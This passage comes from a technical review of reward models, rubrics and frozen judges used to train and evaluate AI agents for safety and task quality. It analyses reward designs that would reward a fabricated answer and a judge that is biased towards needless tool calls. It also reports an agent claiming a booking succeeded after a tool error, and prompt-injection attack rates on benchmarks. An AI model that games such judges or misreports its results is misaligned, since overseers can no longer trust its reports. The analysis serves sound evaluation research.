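Loye and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time. Removing the reply-safety dimension increased risk the most, raising the average on Qwen3-8B from 15.9 to 27.9 per cent, which was higher than with the simple rule. Removing the tool dimension raised it to 21.6 per cent. As in *SafeSearch*, then, the final reply accounts for more of the safety gain than the steps do, although the steps also contribute.

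Removing argument safety instead lowered average risk to 9.7 per cent, and the tool-use score fell from 79.5 to 75.7. Loye and colleagues see this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Many argument criteria reward the agent for filling in a call correctly, so without them it probably has less reason to make calls. If so, the name "argument safety" is misleading. Removing helpfulness also made the agent slightly safer and lowered its tool-use score to 77.4.

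One case study by Loye and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell caution from inability. A user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained with the other online rewards deleted a camera app and a banking app, while the one trained with the rubric asked which apps to remove. The researchers say that this agent detected the risk. Its written reasoning is unreliable evidence, but it contains no mention of risk. The agent wrote that no tool reports app sizes, although the search tool did report them when the other agents called it.

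The results depend on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote, so Loye and colleagues had people revise the rubrics for 200 tasks and scored eight runs per task with both versions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores differed by 0.11 on average. The difference was smallest on harmful tasks (0.07) and largest on sensitive ones (0.19). The revised rubrics were generally stricter. Scores from rubrics written by Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B differed from those based on the revised rubrics by 0.13 and 0.14.

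This support is weaker than it seems. The people who revised the rubrics started from GPT-5.1's text, which favours GPT-5.1 in the comparison. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics afresh five times, its versions differed from one another by 0.12, slightly more than the original differed from the revision. The check also averages each task's eight runs before comparing scores, so it omits the differences between runs that drive GRPO training.

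### A trained safety model as the source of reward

In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained small models specifically to classify agent runs as safe or unsafe, whereas GPT-4o is a general model used as a judge. They then used the small models' classifications as a reward. The 4B version is right about 72 per cent of the time on the group's own benchmark of labelled runs.

The reward combines the verdict $S$ with a score $U$ for completing the task, which code computes from the simulated environment:

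$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{ordinary task}\\ S & \text{malicious request}\\ 0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U & \text{ordinary task with an injected instruction}\end{cases}$$

In the last case, if each score is either 0 or 1, an agent earns 1 for completing the task and ignoring the injection, 0.5 for completing the task but also obeying the injection, and 0.25 for stopping safely without completing the task. An agent that can't both finish the task and stay safe therefore earns more by finishing the task.

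The results fit that ordering. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on safe example runs their judge had selected, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Measure (%) | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score | 57.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench: safe runs | 34.4 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Agent Security Bench: successful attacks | 90.4 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
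| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 77.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| AgentDojo: successful injections | 10.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Reinforcement learning recovered part of the usefulness that fine-tuning had removed, and it improved safety on two tests. But it nearly doubled the rate of successful attacks on Agent Security Bench. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods makes the agent safer while guaranteeing its general usefulness, but each claim fails on at least one test.

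The experiment also needed defences against reward hacking. The policy could drift into writing malformed tool calls, so the trainer leaves runs that contain them out of the update. It also groups each ordinary task with an injected version and a malicious version, so that the agent meets similar requests that call for different behaviour. The experiment doesn't compare its judge with another judge or a simple rule, so it doesn't establish how much a specially trained judge adds.

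### How far these experiments reach

Comparing the methods directly is risky because their starting models and test settings differ. On AgentHarm, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of 18 per cent with a refusal tool available, while Qwen3-8B started at 53 per cent in Loye and colleagues' setup. All the trained models remain vulnerable to attacks on Agent Security Bench, which succeed in 28 to 42 per cent of cases for Agarwal and colleagues' three models (direct injection only), 47 to 78 per cent for Loye and colleagues' three, and 47 per cent for Liu and colleagues' agent.

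The training tasks all come from simulators, so they can be labelled benign or malicious when they are generated, whereas real requests come without labels. Sha and colleagues, Loye and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all use this label to choose the reward formula. Agarwal and colleagues' judge gets no label and has to determine whether the task is benign or malicious itself, so their method could in principle score runs from real use. The sound-therapy group shows the drawback of working without labels, since a reward with a benign label would not have favoured the refusal.

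The runs are also short. Loye and colleagues allow four turns and Agarwal and colleagues allow twenty, so neither experiment tests harm that builds up over a long job. They also don't test what happens when the agent is more capable than its judge, because the judge, GPT-4o, compared runs from agents with at most 14 billion parameters.

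## Training experiments in which rubrics score correctness and quality

Code can't easily check whether a reply to a patient is accurate, includes the necessary warnings and avoids common mistakes. For such tasks, trainers use rubrics similar to those Loye and colleagues used for safety. Loye and colleagues applied their criteria mostly with code, but here a frozen language model applies them.

### How a rubric becomes a number

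Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that much later work builds on. For each training question, a language model reads a reference answer, writes a list of criteria, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. The trainer can then use the list to produce a reward in two ways.

In the first, a judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

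$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which an answer meets by avoiding the mistake it describes.

In the second, the judge reads the answer together with the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. How much each criterion counts therefore depends on the judge.

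Suppose the rubric for the Norvane question has four criteria: the right end date (essential), the start date and length that determine it (important), the name of the source (optional) and no invented clause about automatic renewal (a pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. The table shows the scores for four answers, treated as one GRPO group.

| Answer | Date (1.0) | Explanation (0.7) | Source (0.3) | Nothing invented (0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
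|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right date only | yes | no | no | yes | 0.66 | +0.50 |
| B: wrong date, with explanation and source | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.66 | +0.50 |
| C: right date, explanation and source, plus an invented clause | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.69 | +0.72 |
| D: wrong date only | no | no | no | yes | 0.31 | −1.72 |

A and B get the same reward because an important and an optional criterion together weigh as much as an essential one. Training therefore reinforces the answer with the wrong date as strongly as the one with the right date, and the answer with the invented clause most of all. The instructions for writing the medical rubrics describe an answer as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, which a gate would enforce but a weighted sum doesn't.

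A judge that gives an overall rating could treat the wrong date as disqualifying, but nobody can tell afterwards which criterion produced the rating.

### What Rubrics as Rewards found

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, averaging 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Each answer was a single response written without tools.

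The main baseline was the same judge rating answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with this baseline, overall ratings with a rubric gave relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench (5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians) and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions). They also worked better than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call brittle. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct.

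Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8 |
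| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric beat the unaided rating by 12.0 points, and comparing each answer with a reference beat it by 7.8. Even the weakest rubric did better than that comparison, but only by 0.3 points, a gap Gunjal and colleagues call significant. A rubric without a reference did as well as a reference alone, which matters for tasks where nobody has written a good answer yet.

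Using only the rubric's essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent, but leaving out the pitfalls did not change it, and leaving out the category labels raised it to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The instructions required each one to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so an answer meets the criterion by making the mistake. One published medical rubric has a pitfall worded this way, although Gunjal and colleagues describe pitfalls as positively worded in training. If some pitfalls kept the original wording in training, a weighted sum would reward the mistake.

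GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench gain may partly reflect its grading errors, as in *SafeSearch*. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to this problem because its multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four different judges and concluded that rubrics make the choice of judge matter less. The policies scored between 25.0 and 27.9 per cent with rubrics, and between 22.0 and 25.4 without them. The range without rubrics is wider only because of the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, whose policy improved from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent with rubrics. With the 14B judge, rubrics added 0.1 points. Rubrics may well help weak judges most, but the evidence for this is a single comparison.

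### Refining the criteria

A model that writes a rubric in one attempt can easily choose bad criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested how such rubrics affect judges that choose the better of two answers. On 350 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 per cent with a rubric it had written from the question alone. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The accuracy with a rubric may be lower than that because the judge can't choose between two answers with equal totals.

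Their remedy starts with eight sample answers to each question. If more than two of them meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers from poor ones, so a model splits it into narrower criteria. "Explains the end date" might become "gives the start date" and "gives the length of the contract". One filter then removes criteria that overlap with existing ones, and another removes criteria that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those of GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

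If GPT-4o makes a mistake that the weaker model avoids, the second filter discards the criterion that would have caught the mistake.

Overlapping criteria also count the same merit more than once. Shen and colleagues correct for this with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between the criteria's verdicts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If three criteria have the same variance, two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both, the weights are in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1. Together, the overlapping pair then counts about one and a half times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much with equal weights. Estimating the covariances requires verdicts on sample answers but no human labels.

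The table gives the percentage of correct choices on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Rubric | GPT-4o: JudgeBench / PPE | Llama 3.1-405B: JudgeBench / PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 / 67.1 | 57.4 / 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 / 55.2 | 41.5 / 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 / 64.7 | 56.0 / 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 / 71.2 | 61.1 / 68.2 |
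| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 / 73.7 | 64.8 / 70.9 |

Even rubrics written with sample answers lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, but refined rubrics raised it in all four. The weights account for 2.5 to 3.7 points of that gain.

Shen and colleagues then used the refined rubrics to train two small policies on ordinary user conversations. Reward rose by up to 160 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 60 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for earlier rubric methods. A larger rise in reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers, particularly when the methods use different rubrics. Their reported improvement on two outside tests, HealthBench-Hard and BiGGen Bench, is better evidence. These experiments again concern single answers rather than whole agent runs.

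### Treating criteria like exam questions

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address the tie between answers A and B. They replace the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing. Each answer has a hidden quality $z$. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

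$$P(c_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together, on the assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the question, and the trainer updates that network with fresh verdicts as the policy changes.

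This separates A from B, but not always in the right order. Suppose the date has difficulty 1, the explanation and the source have difficulty 0, the pitfall has difficulty −1, all discriminations are 1, and $z$ has a variance of 1. Then A gets 0.06 and B gets 0.55, because B meets three criteria and A meets only two. If the date's discrimination is 2 instead, A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.52.

A criterion can be important even if its discrimination is low. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge this, and they intend the method for rubrics whose criteria all measure one shared quality. Safety criteria often measure something else. An agent that opens the restricted file may do everything else very well. The criterion against opening it would then have low discrimination, and breaking the rule would hardly lower the reward.

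Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions, again with single answers, and GPT-5.5 judged every criterion. The resulting model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on weighted sums. On the hardest medical and scientific criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each method had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could be due to chance. The measure also counts every criterion equally, while the baseline was trained to maximise a weighted sum, which may slightly favour the new method.

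Discrimination seems to add little. Yazdani and colleagues used a model to predict one verdict on an answer from the answer's other verdicts. The model ranked a met criterion above an unmet one 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent when all discriminations were fixed at 1.

The reduction in judging may be more useful. Ten criteria and eight answers require 80 verdicts per question. The model can estimate which criterion would reveal most about the current answers, so the trainer can have that one judged first and stop early. A policy trained with half the verdicts scored within 0.1 points of one trained on weighted sums of all of them. This would save more work in judging agents, whose runs take much longer to read than a single answer.

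### Three verdicts on an agent run

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, apply a judge's verdicts to whole agent runs. Their agent, built on Qwen3-4B, searches a library for suitable tools and then calls them, several at once where possible. During training, software imitates the tools. The judge, Qwen3-235B, reads the task, the tool calls with their results and the final answer, but not the agent's reasoning. It gives three verdicts:

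- Quality: the answer correctly completes everything the user requested.
- Faithfulness: the tool results support every claim that the answer attributes to them.
- Utility: the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the answer makes of them.

Each verdict can be yes, partial or no, and only a yes counts.

| Quality | Faithfulness | Utility | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
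| yes | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| yes or no | no | yes | 0 |
| no | yes | no | −0.5 |
| yes or no | no | no | −0.5 |

The agent can earn another 0.1 for finding the tools used in a reference solution and 0.4 for calling them successfully. A run with all the right calls and a faithful but incorrect answer therefore earns 1.0 out of a possible 2.0. A plausible answer that no tool output supports earns −0.5 if the task needed outside information.

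This table gives the agent no reason to be honest when its tools fail. Reporting the failure truthfully earns −0.5, the same as making up an answer. If the judge wrongly accepts the made-up answer as complete and faithful, the reward rises to 0.5, so inventing an answer can only help. According to the judge's instructions, the reason for this choice is that the tasks are meant to be completable, which is true of the training set but often not of real work.

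The judge's instructions also exclude safety, legality and ethics. The judge can see each call and its arguments, but it would give 1.5 to both the agent that read the permitted summary and the agent that opened the restricted contract.

Code supplies two smaller rewards, one for correct formatting and one for planning calls in a workable order, so that a tool that needs a customer number runs after the tool that looks it up. The trainer multiplies the planning reward by the answer reward, which is limited to between 0 and 1. When the planning reward was instead given regardless of the answer, success on ToolBench, a test of tool use with 765 tasks, fell from 49.7 to 40.6 per cent, below the 44.6 per cent the agent reached with no planning reward. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be internally consistent and still leave out tools the task needs.

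The next table compares stages of training. API-Bank is a second test, with 50 tasks scored by code. "Rewards added up" means ordinary GRPO on the sum of the rewards. "Normalised separately" means that the trainer computes an advantage for each kind of reward and then combines the advantages.

| Training | ToolBench: success (%) | API-Bank: success (%) | API-Bank: correct calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
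| None | 22.1 | 16.0 | 35.9 |
| Example runs | 31.9 | 20.0 | 43.5 |
| Example runs, then GRPO with rewards added up | 47.0 | 14.0 | 52.7 |
| Example runs, then GRPO with rewards normalised separately | 49.7 | 24.0 | 58.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped a good deal on ToolBench, where GPT-4.1 decides whether a run succeeded. On API-Bank, success rose from 20 to 24 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The rise in correct calls, which code also measured, is more convincing.

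Yue and colleagues report that, with two attempts per task, their 4B agent scores 59.9 per cent on ToolBench and the best system based on GPT-4.1 scores 55.5. These figures are averages over three groups of tasks, with each group counted equally regardless of size. The trained agent leads on the two groups that need several tools, which contain 230 and 61 tasks, and trails on the 474 tasks that need only one. If every task counts equally, its lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 0.4, with scores of 60.4 and 60.0. Matching GPT-4.1 with a 4B model is still a good result.

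Yue and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 100 runs. It agreed with them on 89 per cent of the verdicts for quality, 83 per cent for faithfulness and 81 per cent for utility. The reward depends on all three verdicts at once, and the judge must have got all three right on between 53 and 81 per cent of runs. They didn't compare the three verdicts with a single pass or fail, so it isn't clear how much splitting the judgement into three helps.

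### When a different judge gives the reward

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used Gunjal and colleagues' questions and rubrics but varied the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges and tested the resulting policies on the English part of HealthBench, again with single answers. The policies scored between 29.6 and 33.9 per cent, up from 25.7 before training. Training therefore raised the score by 3.9 to 8.2 points, and the choice of judge made a difference of up to 4.3 points.

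The ranking also depended on how long the answers could be. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 32.2 per cent in the full test. On a sample of 1,000 conversations with a tighter length limit, it scored 20.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 26.6 per cent, because nearly all its answers reached the limit.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the ratings of two judges, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave 30.7 per cent, between the results for each judge alone. Next, they removed disputed answers from the update. If the two ratings differ by more than 30 per cent of the scale, the trainer replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. Removing disputed answers raised the score to 34.7 per cent.

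The best version pairs DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini. It scores an answer by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability a judge assigns to each, rather than using the rating the judge writes. A judge whose probabilities are more concentrated gets more weight. With disputed answers also removed, this version reached 36.4 per cent.

Both the training reward and the test involved GPT-4o-mini, so Liu and colleagues had an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the same answers.

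| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini (%) | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, best version | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers removed | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |

Under the new grader, the best version keeps its lead. The policies trained with OpenAI's judges alone lose 3 to 5 points, more than the others, so part of their apparent gain depended on an OpenAI model doing the grading. Liu and colleagues say the rankings stay similar, but one important comparison reverses, with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair now doing worse than DeepSeek alone.

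The effect of removing disputed answers is less clear. Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds on the smaller HealthBench sample. The model scored 31.4 per cent with no answers removed, 27.3 with 2 per cent removed, 33.0 with 5 per cent removed and 30.1 with 9 per cent removed. There is no obvious reason why removing 2 per cent should lower the score by four points when removing 5 per cent raises it by almost two. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause, and if so, they are about as large as the whole spread among the five judges. On GPQA-Diamond, where the figures average five training runs, the best version scored 41.2 per cent and the best single judge 40.6, which Liu and colleagues describe as not a significant difference.

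Their case studies also raise a doubt about what the filter removes. In one question on medical ethics, an essential criterion required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand. The policy's answer said the opposite. DeepSeek rated it 1.96 and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, so the filter discarded it, although DeepSeek's low rating was right. In further training runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of disputed cases.

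So the disputes mostly reflect one lenient judge. If GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 1.5 points higher than DeepSeek did, the two would rank the answers identically, but the filter would discard them all. Subtracting each judge's group average from its scores before comparing them would avoid this. Discarding disputed runs would still be risky for safety, because a violation that only one judge flags would go unpunished. Liu and colleagues mention this risk.

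By contrast, a single judge's verdict is enough to trigger the veto that Song and colleagues used for their caregiver agent. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-397B as the judge, which also scored each dialogue against checklists for progress on the care task, respectful manner and the patient's final state. For the tests, they switched to Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, as the judge.

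This outside judge scored the agent's quality of care at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 before training and 0.67 after ordinary GRPO with the same training judge. Safety violations fell from 22.4 per cent of dialogues before training to 2.1 per cent after it. Without the veto, the full method had the same quality score, but violations occurred in 6.8 per cent of dialogues. Ten human raters, six of them caregivers, preferred the agent's care to that of the baselines they compared it with.

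The gains therefore don't depend on the training judge doing the grading. But Claude applied the same four conditions for a violation as the training judge, and its checklists covered mostly the same points, so a mistake in the definitions would not show up in these scores. The dialogues last about ten turns, longer than the single answers in most rubric experiments, but the agent only talks to a simulated patient and doesn't call tools.

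## Tests of how accurately frozen judges read agent runs

Most of the training experiments checked their judges only briefly. Yue and colleagues, for example, compared theirs with human labels on 100 runs. Other researchers have tested judges separately, usually on larger collections of finished runs, which gives a better idea of how often a judge is wrong and whether it tends to be too lenient or too strict.

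### Two kinds of error

To test a frozen judge, researchers show it agent runs whose results they already know, withhold those results, and compare its verdicts with them. They can take the results from the end state of a simulated environment, from experts who read the runs, or from other language models, and the test is only as reliable as that source. The judge makes a false pass, also called over-crediting, when it accepts a failed run, and a false fail when it rejects a successful one.

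The effect of these mistakes depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the judge passes 90 per cent of the successes and 15 per cent of the failures. It then passes 180 successes and 120 failures, so 40 per cent of the runs it passes are failures. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates and compares the judge with one that fails every run without reading it.

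| Runs that succeed (%) | Failures among passed runs (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of failing everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 85 | 95 |
| 20 | 40 | 86 | 80 |
| 50 | 14 | 88 | 50 |
| 80 | 4 | 89 | 20 |

The judge's accuracy hardly changes, but a pass from it means much less on hard tasks than on easy ones.

If an agent succeeds on 20 per cent of its runs and a trainer fine-tunes a model on the runs the judge passed, 40 per cent of the training examples will be failures. In reinforcement learning, the gap between the judge's pass rates for successful and failed runs matters more. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $0.9p + 0.15(1-p) = 0.15 + 0.75p$. If the judge's errors are random, the reward still rises with the chance of success, and the errors only slow learning.

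### Choosing the better of two runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge must choose the better one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The pairs belong to four families. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among 21 judges and reward models.

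| Family | Pairs | Most common fault in the worse run | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | Complying with the request (44%) | 41–85 |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | Claiming to have used a tool (44%) | 50–76 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Redundant calls (54%) | 36–85 |
| Recovering from tool errors | 361 | Repeating the failed call (27%) | 49–75 |

About 70 per cent of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models, including the mistakes they made. The rest contain deliberate faults. Fixed rules create some of these by dropping a constraint, changing an amount or repeating a call that has just failed. A language model creates the others by making small edits to the text of a good run, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. The researchers matched the two runs in each pair for length, so that a judge can't do well just by preferring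 the longer one. This didn't fully work for refusals, where the worse run averages 2,233 tokens and the better one 1,219, which gives an advantage to a judge that prefers short runs.

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0 per cent accuracy across seven subsets. A trained reward model with 70 billion parameters, which scores each run separately, reached 69.2 per cent, and the best model trained to compare pairs of runs reached 66.5. Size explains little of the variation. GPT-5 scored 68.5 per cent and the small Qwen3-4B scored 67.4, while a trained reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 52.8. Qwen-Plus also produced 17.5 per cent of the runs in the collection, which may have helped it if judges favour their own runs.

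A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time gives a weak training signal. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, each of four runs can win up to three comparisons. With such a judge, the best run wins 2.1 comparisons on average and the worst wins 0.9, compared with 3 and 0 under a perfect judge. Ordinary groups may be easier to judge than these test pairs, which the researchers deliberately made difficult.

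Some of the errors may also be differences of opinion. Three language models scored the runs to produce the labels, and the researchers kept a pair only if another model agreed on which run was better. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86), but this figure doesn't measure their agreement with the models' labels. In the planning family, Wang and colleagues list redundant calls as the main fault in more than half of the worse runs, and fabrication in only 4 per cent. A judge that favours an extra check before an answer will disagree with the labels on many of these pairs. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, at 85 per cent, but scored 46 per cent on the hardest multi-turn plans. It may be unable to follow such plans, or it may penalise redundant calls less than the labelling models did.

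Wang and colleagues found that when a question needed no tool, judges often preferred a run with needless tool calls to a direct answer. An agent trained on such verdicts could raise its reward by adding needless calls, which a step penalty is meant to discourage. Judges also tended to credit any retry after an error, even an exact repeat of the failed call, and to overlook a harmful last step after a long series of helpful ones.

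Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens. Above 32,000 tokens it fell sharply, and several judges did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for judges that read both runs at once. But the longest run in the set has 29,622 tokens, and the average is below 7,000 in every subset, so very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens together. Judges may well struggle with long runs, but this part of the evidence is weak.

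### Damaging a good run on purpose

A test can also avoid labelling altogether. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, starts from a run known to be correct and damages a copy of it, so the original is the better run by construction. The nine kinds of damage include:

- removing an intermediate step, or cutting the run off halfway
- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- changing, removing or adding an argument in a call
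- altering the result a tool returned
- padding the run with repeated steps.

The judge sees every pair in both orders, which shows whether its choice depends on which run comes first. The padded copies test whether it prefers longer runs, and the copies with invented tools test whether it checks the calls against the list of tools the agent had. A low score on one kind of damage therefore points to a particular weakness, which a single accuracy figure couldn't identify.

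KC has so far applied the method only to written answers, with one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and ten reference answers per language. In English, the judge preferred the undamaged answer 81.5 per cent of the time, but its verdict stayed the same for only 63 per cent of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. So a judge could look fairly accurate even if many of its verdicts depended on that order.

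The test for agent runs has its own weak points. Removing a step makes a run worse only if the step was useful. Some of the damage is also crude, such as reversing the letters of an argument, which is easier to notice than a plausible path to the wrong file. And in the combined score for written answers, the deduction for favouring padding applies only if the judge chooses the padded version more than half the time. If the score for runs keeps that rule, a judge could prefer pointless extra steps in half of all cases without a deduction.

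### Rewriting the rubric to reduce over-crediting

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false passes do more harm than false fails. A false pass can put a broken agent into service and inflates the reported success rate, while a false fail wastes a good run or forces a retry. This argument applies better to testing than to training, because when successes are rare, a judge that fails most of them leaves the policy with very little to learn from.

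To reduce false passes, the researchers rewrite the judge's rubric and leave its weights unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, starts with a general rubric and scores a few runs from τ-bench, which, like τ²-bench, checks the final state of a database. A language model then reads the rubric, the runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and writes a new rubric. The new rubric must describe evidence visible in a run, so that the judge can apply it without knowing the outcome. The researchers repeat this process for about 200 judging calls and keep the version that agrees best with the outcomes of 26 other runs.

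They tested the result on 62 further runs, of which 10 had succeeded.

| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6 |
| General rubric with four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3 |
| Rewritten rubric | 2 | 6 | 77.4 |
| Failing every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9 |

Quinn and colleagues say the new rubric over-credits about half as often as the general one, but going from 9 to 6 is a reduction of a third. The difference comes from three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric one time in four. The new rubric may also be stricter rather than more accurate. The general rubric passed 11 runs, and if three of those verdicts were changed to "fail" at random, all three would be runs that had truly failed about half the time.

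In one of the three runs, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A judge that relies on the final message misses this sort of failure. With the new rubric, the judge failed the run, but it cited the criterion on verifying the customer's identity, which has little to do with a payment error. Verdicts are easier to check when the judge names a criterion, though it can name the wrong one.

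Neither rubric makes this judge fit to supply rewards for training. With the new rubric, 6 of the 8 runs it passed had failed the task. It passed 20 per cent of successes and 11.5 per cent of failures, so a successful run would receive on average only 0.085 more reward than a failed one, compared with 0.75 in the earlier example. On WebShop, a simulated shop, it passed nearly half of the failed purchases with either rubric (22 and 23 out of 47). Quinn and colleagues used the same 7B model as agent and judge, and a stronger judge might benefit more from a better rubric, or need it less.

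### Deciding only the clear cases

A judge that is unreliable on average may still be reliable on clear cases. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, let the judge decide only those cases. The judge gives each run a probability of success. Runs below a lower threshold fail automatically, runs above an upper threshold pass, and people decide the rest. The aim is to set each threshold so that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 10 per cent of the automatic verdicts on that side are wrong.

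To find a threshold, they test 40 candidates on labelled runs. For each candidate, software repeatedly draws tasks at random with replacement and computes the error rate each time. It accepts the candidate if the error rate stays within the limit in 99.875 per cent of the draws. This is stricter than 95 per cent because each candidate tested is another chance of a lucky result. Of the accepted thresholds, the software picks the one that decides the most runs.

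It draws whole tasks instead of single runs because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One of the test sets contains 520 runs in a command-line terminal, but they cover only 13 tasks and carry about as much information as 30 independent runs. A standard method that treats runs as independent can therefore be too confident. On a set of simple web tasks with a limit of 20 per cent, it accepted a threshold that decided 98 per cent of the runs, and the error exceeded the limit in 17.5 per cent of resamples instead of at most 5. (Only 16 per cent of those runs had succeeded, so rejecting all of them unread would also have met the limit on average.)

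The guarantee is approximate. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the error exceeded the limit in at most 1 per cent of trials, but there is no proof for a limited number of tasks. The methods that have such a proof accepted no threshold on the real data.

The table shows how much of the work each judge could take over at a limit of 10 per cent. The web runs come from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 expert-labelled runs from five web benchmarks, and the tool-use runs come from τ²-bench.

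| Judge | Web runs decided (%) | Tool-use runs decided (%) |
|---|---|---|
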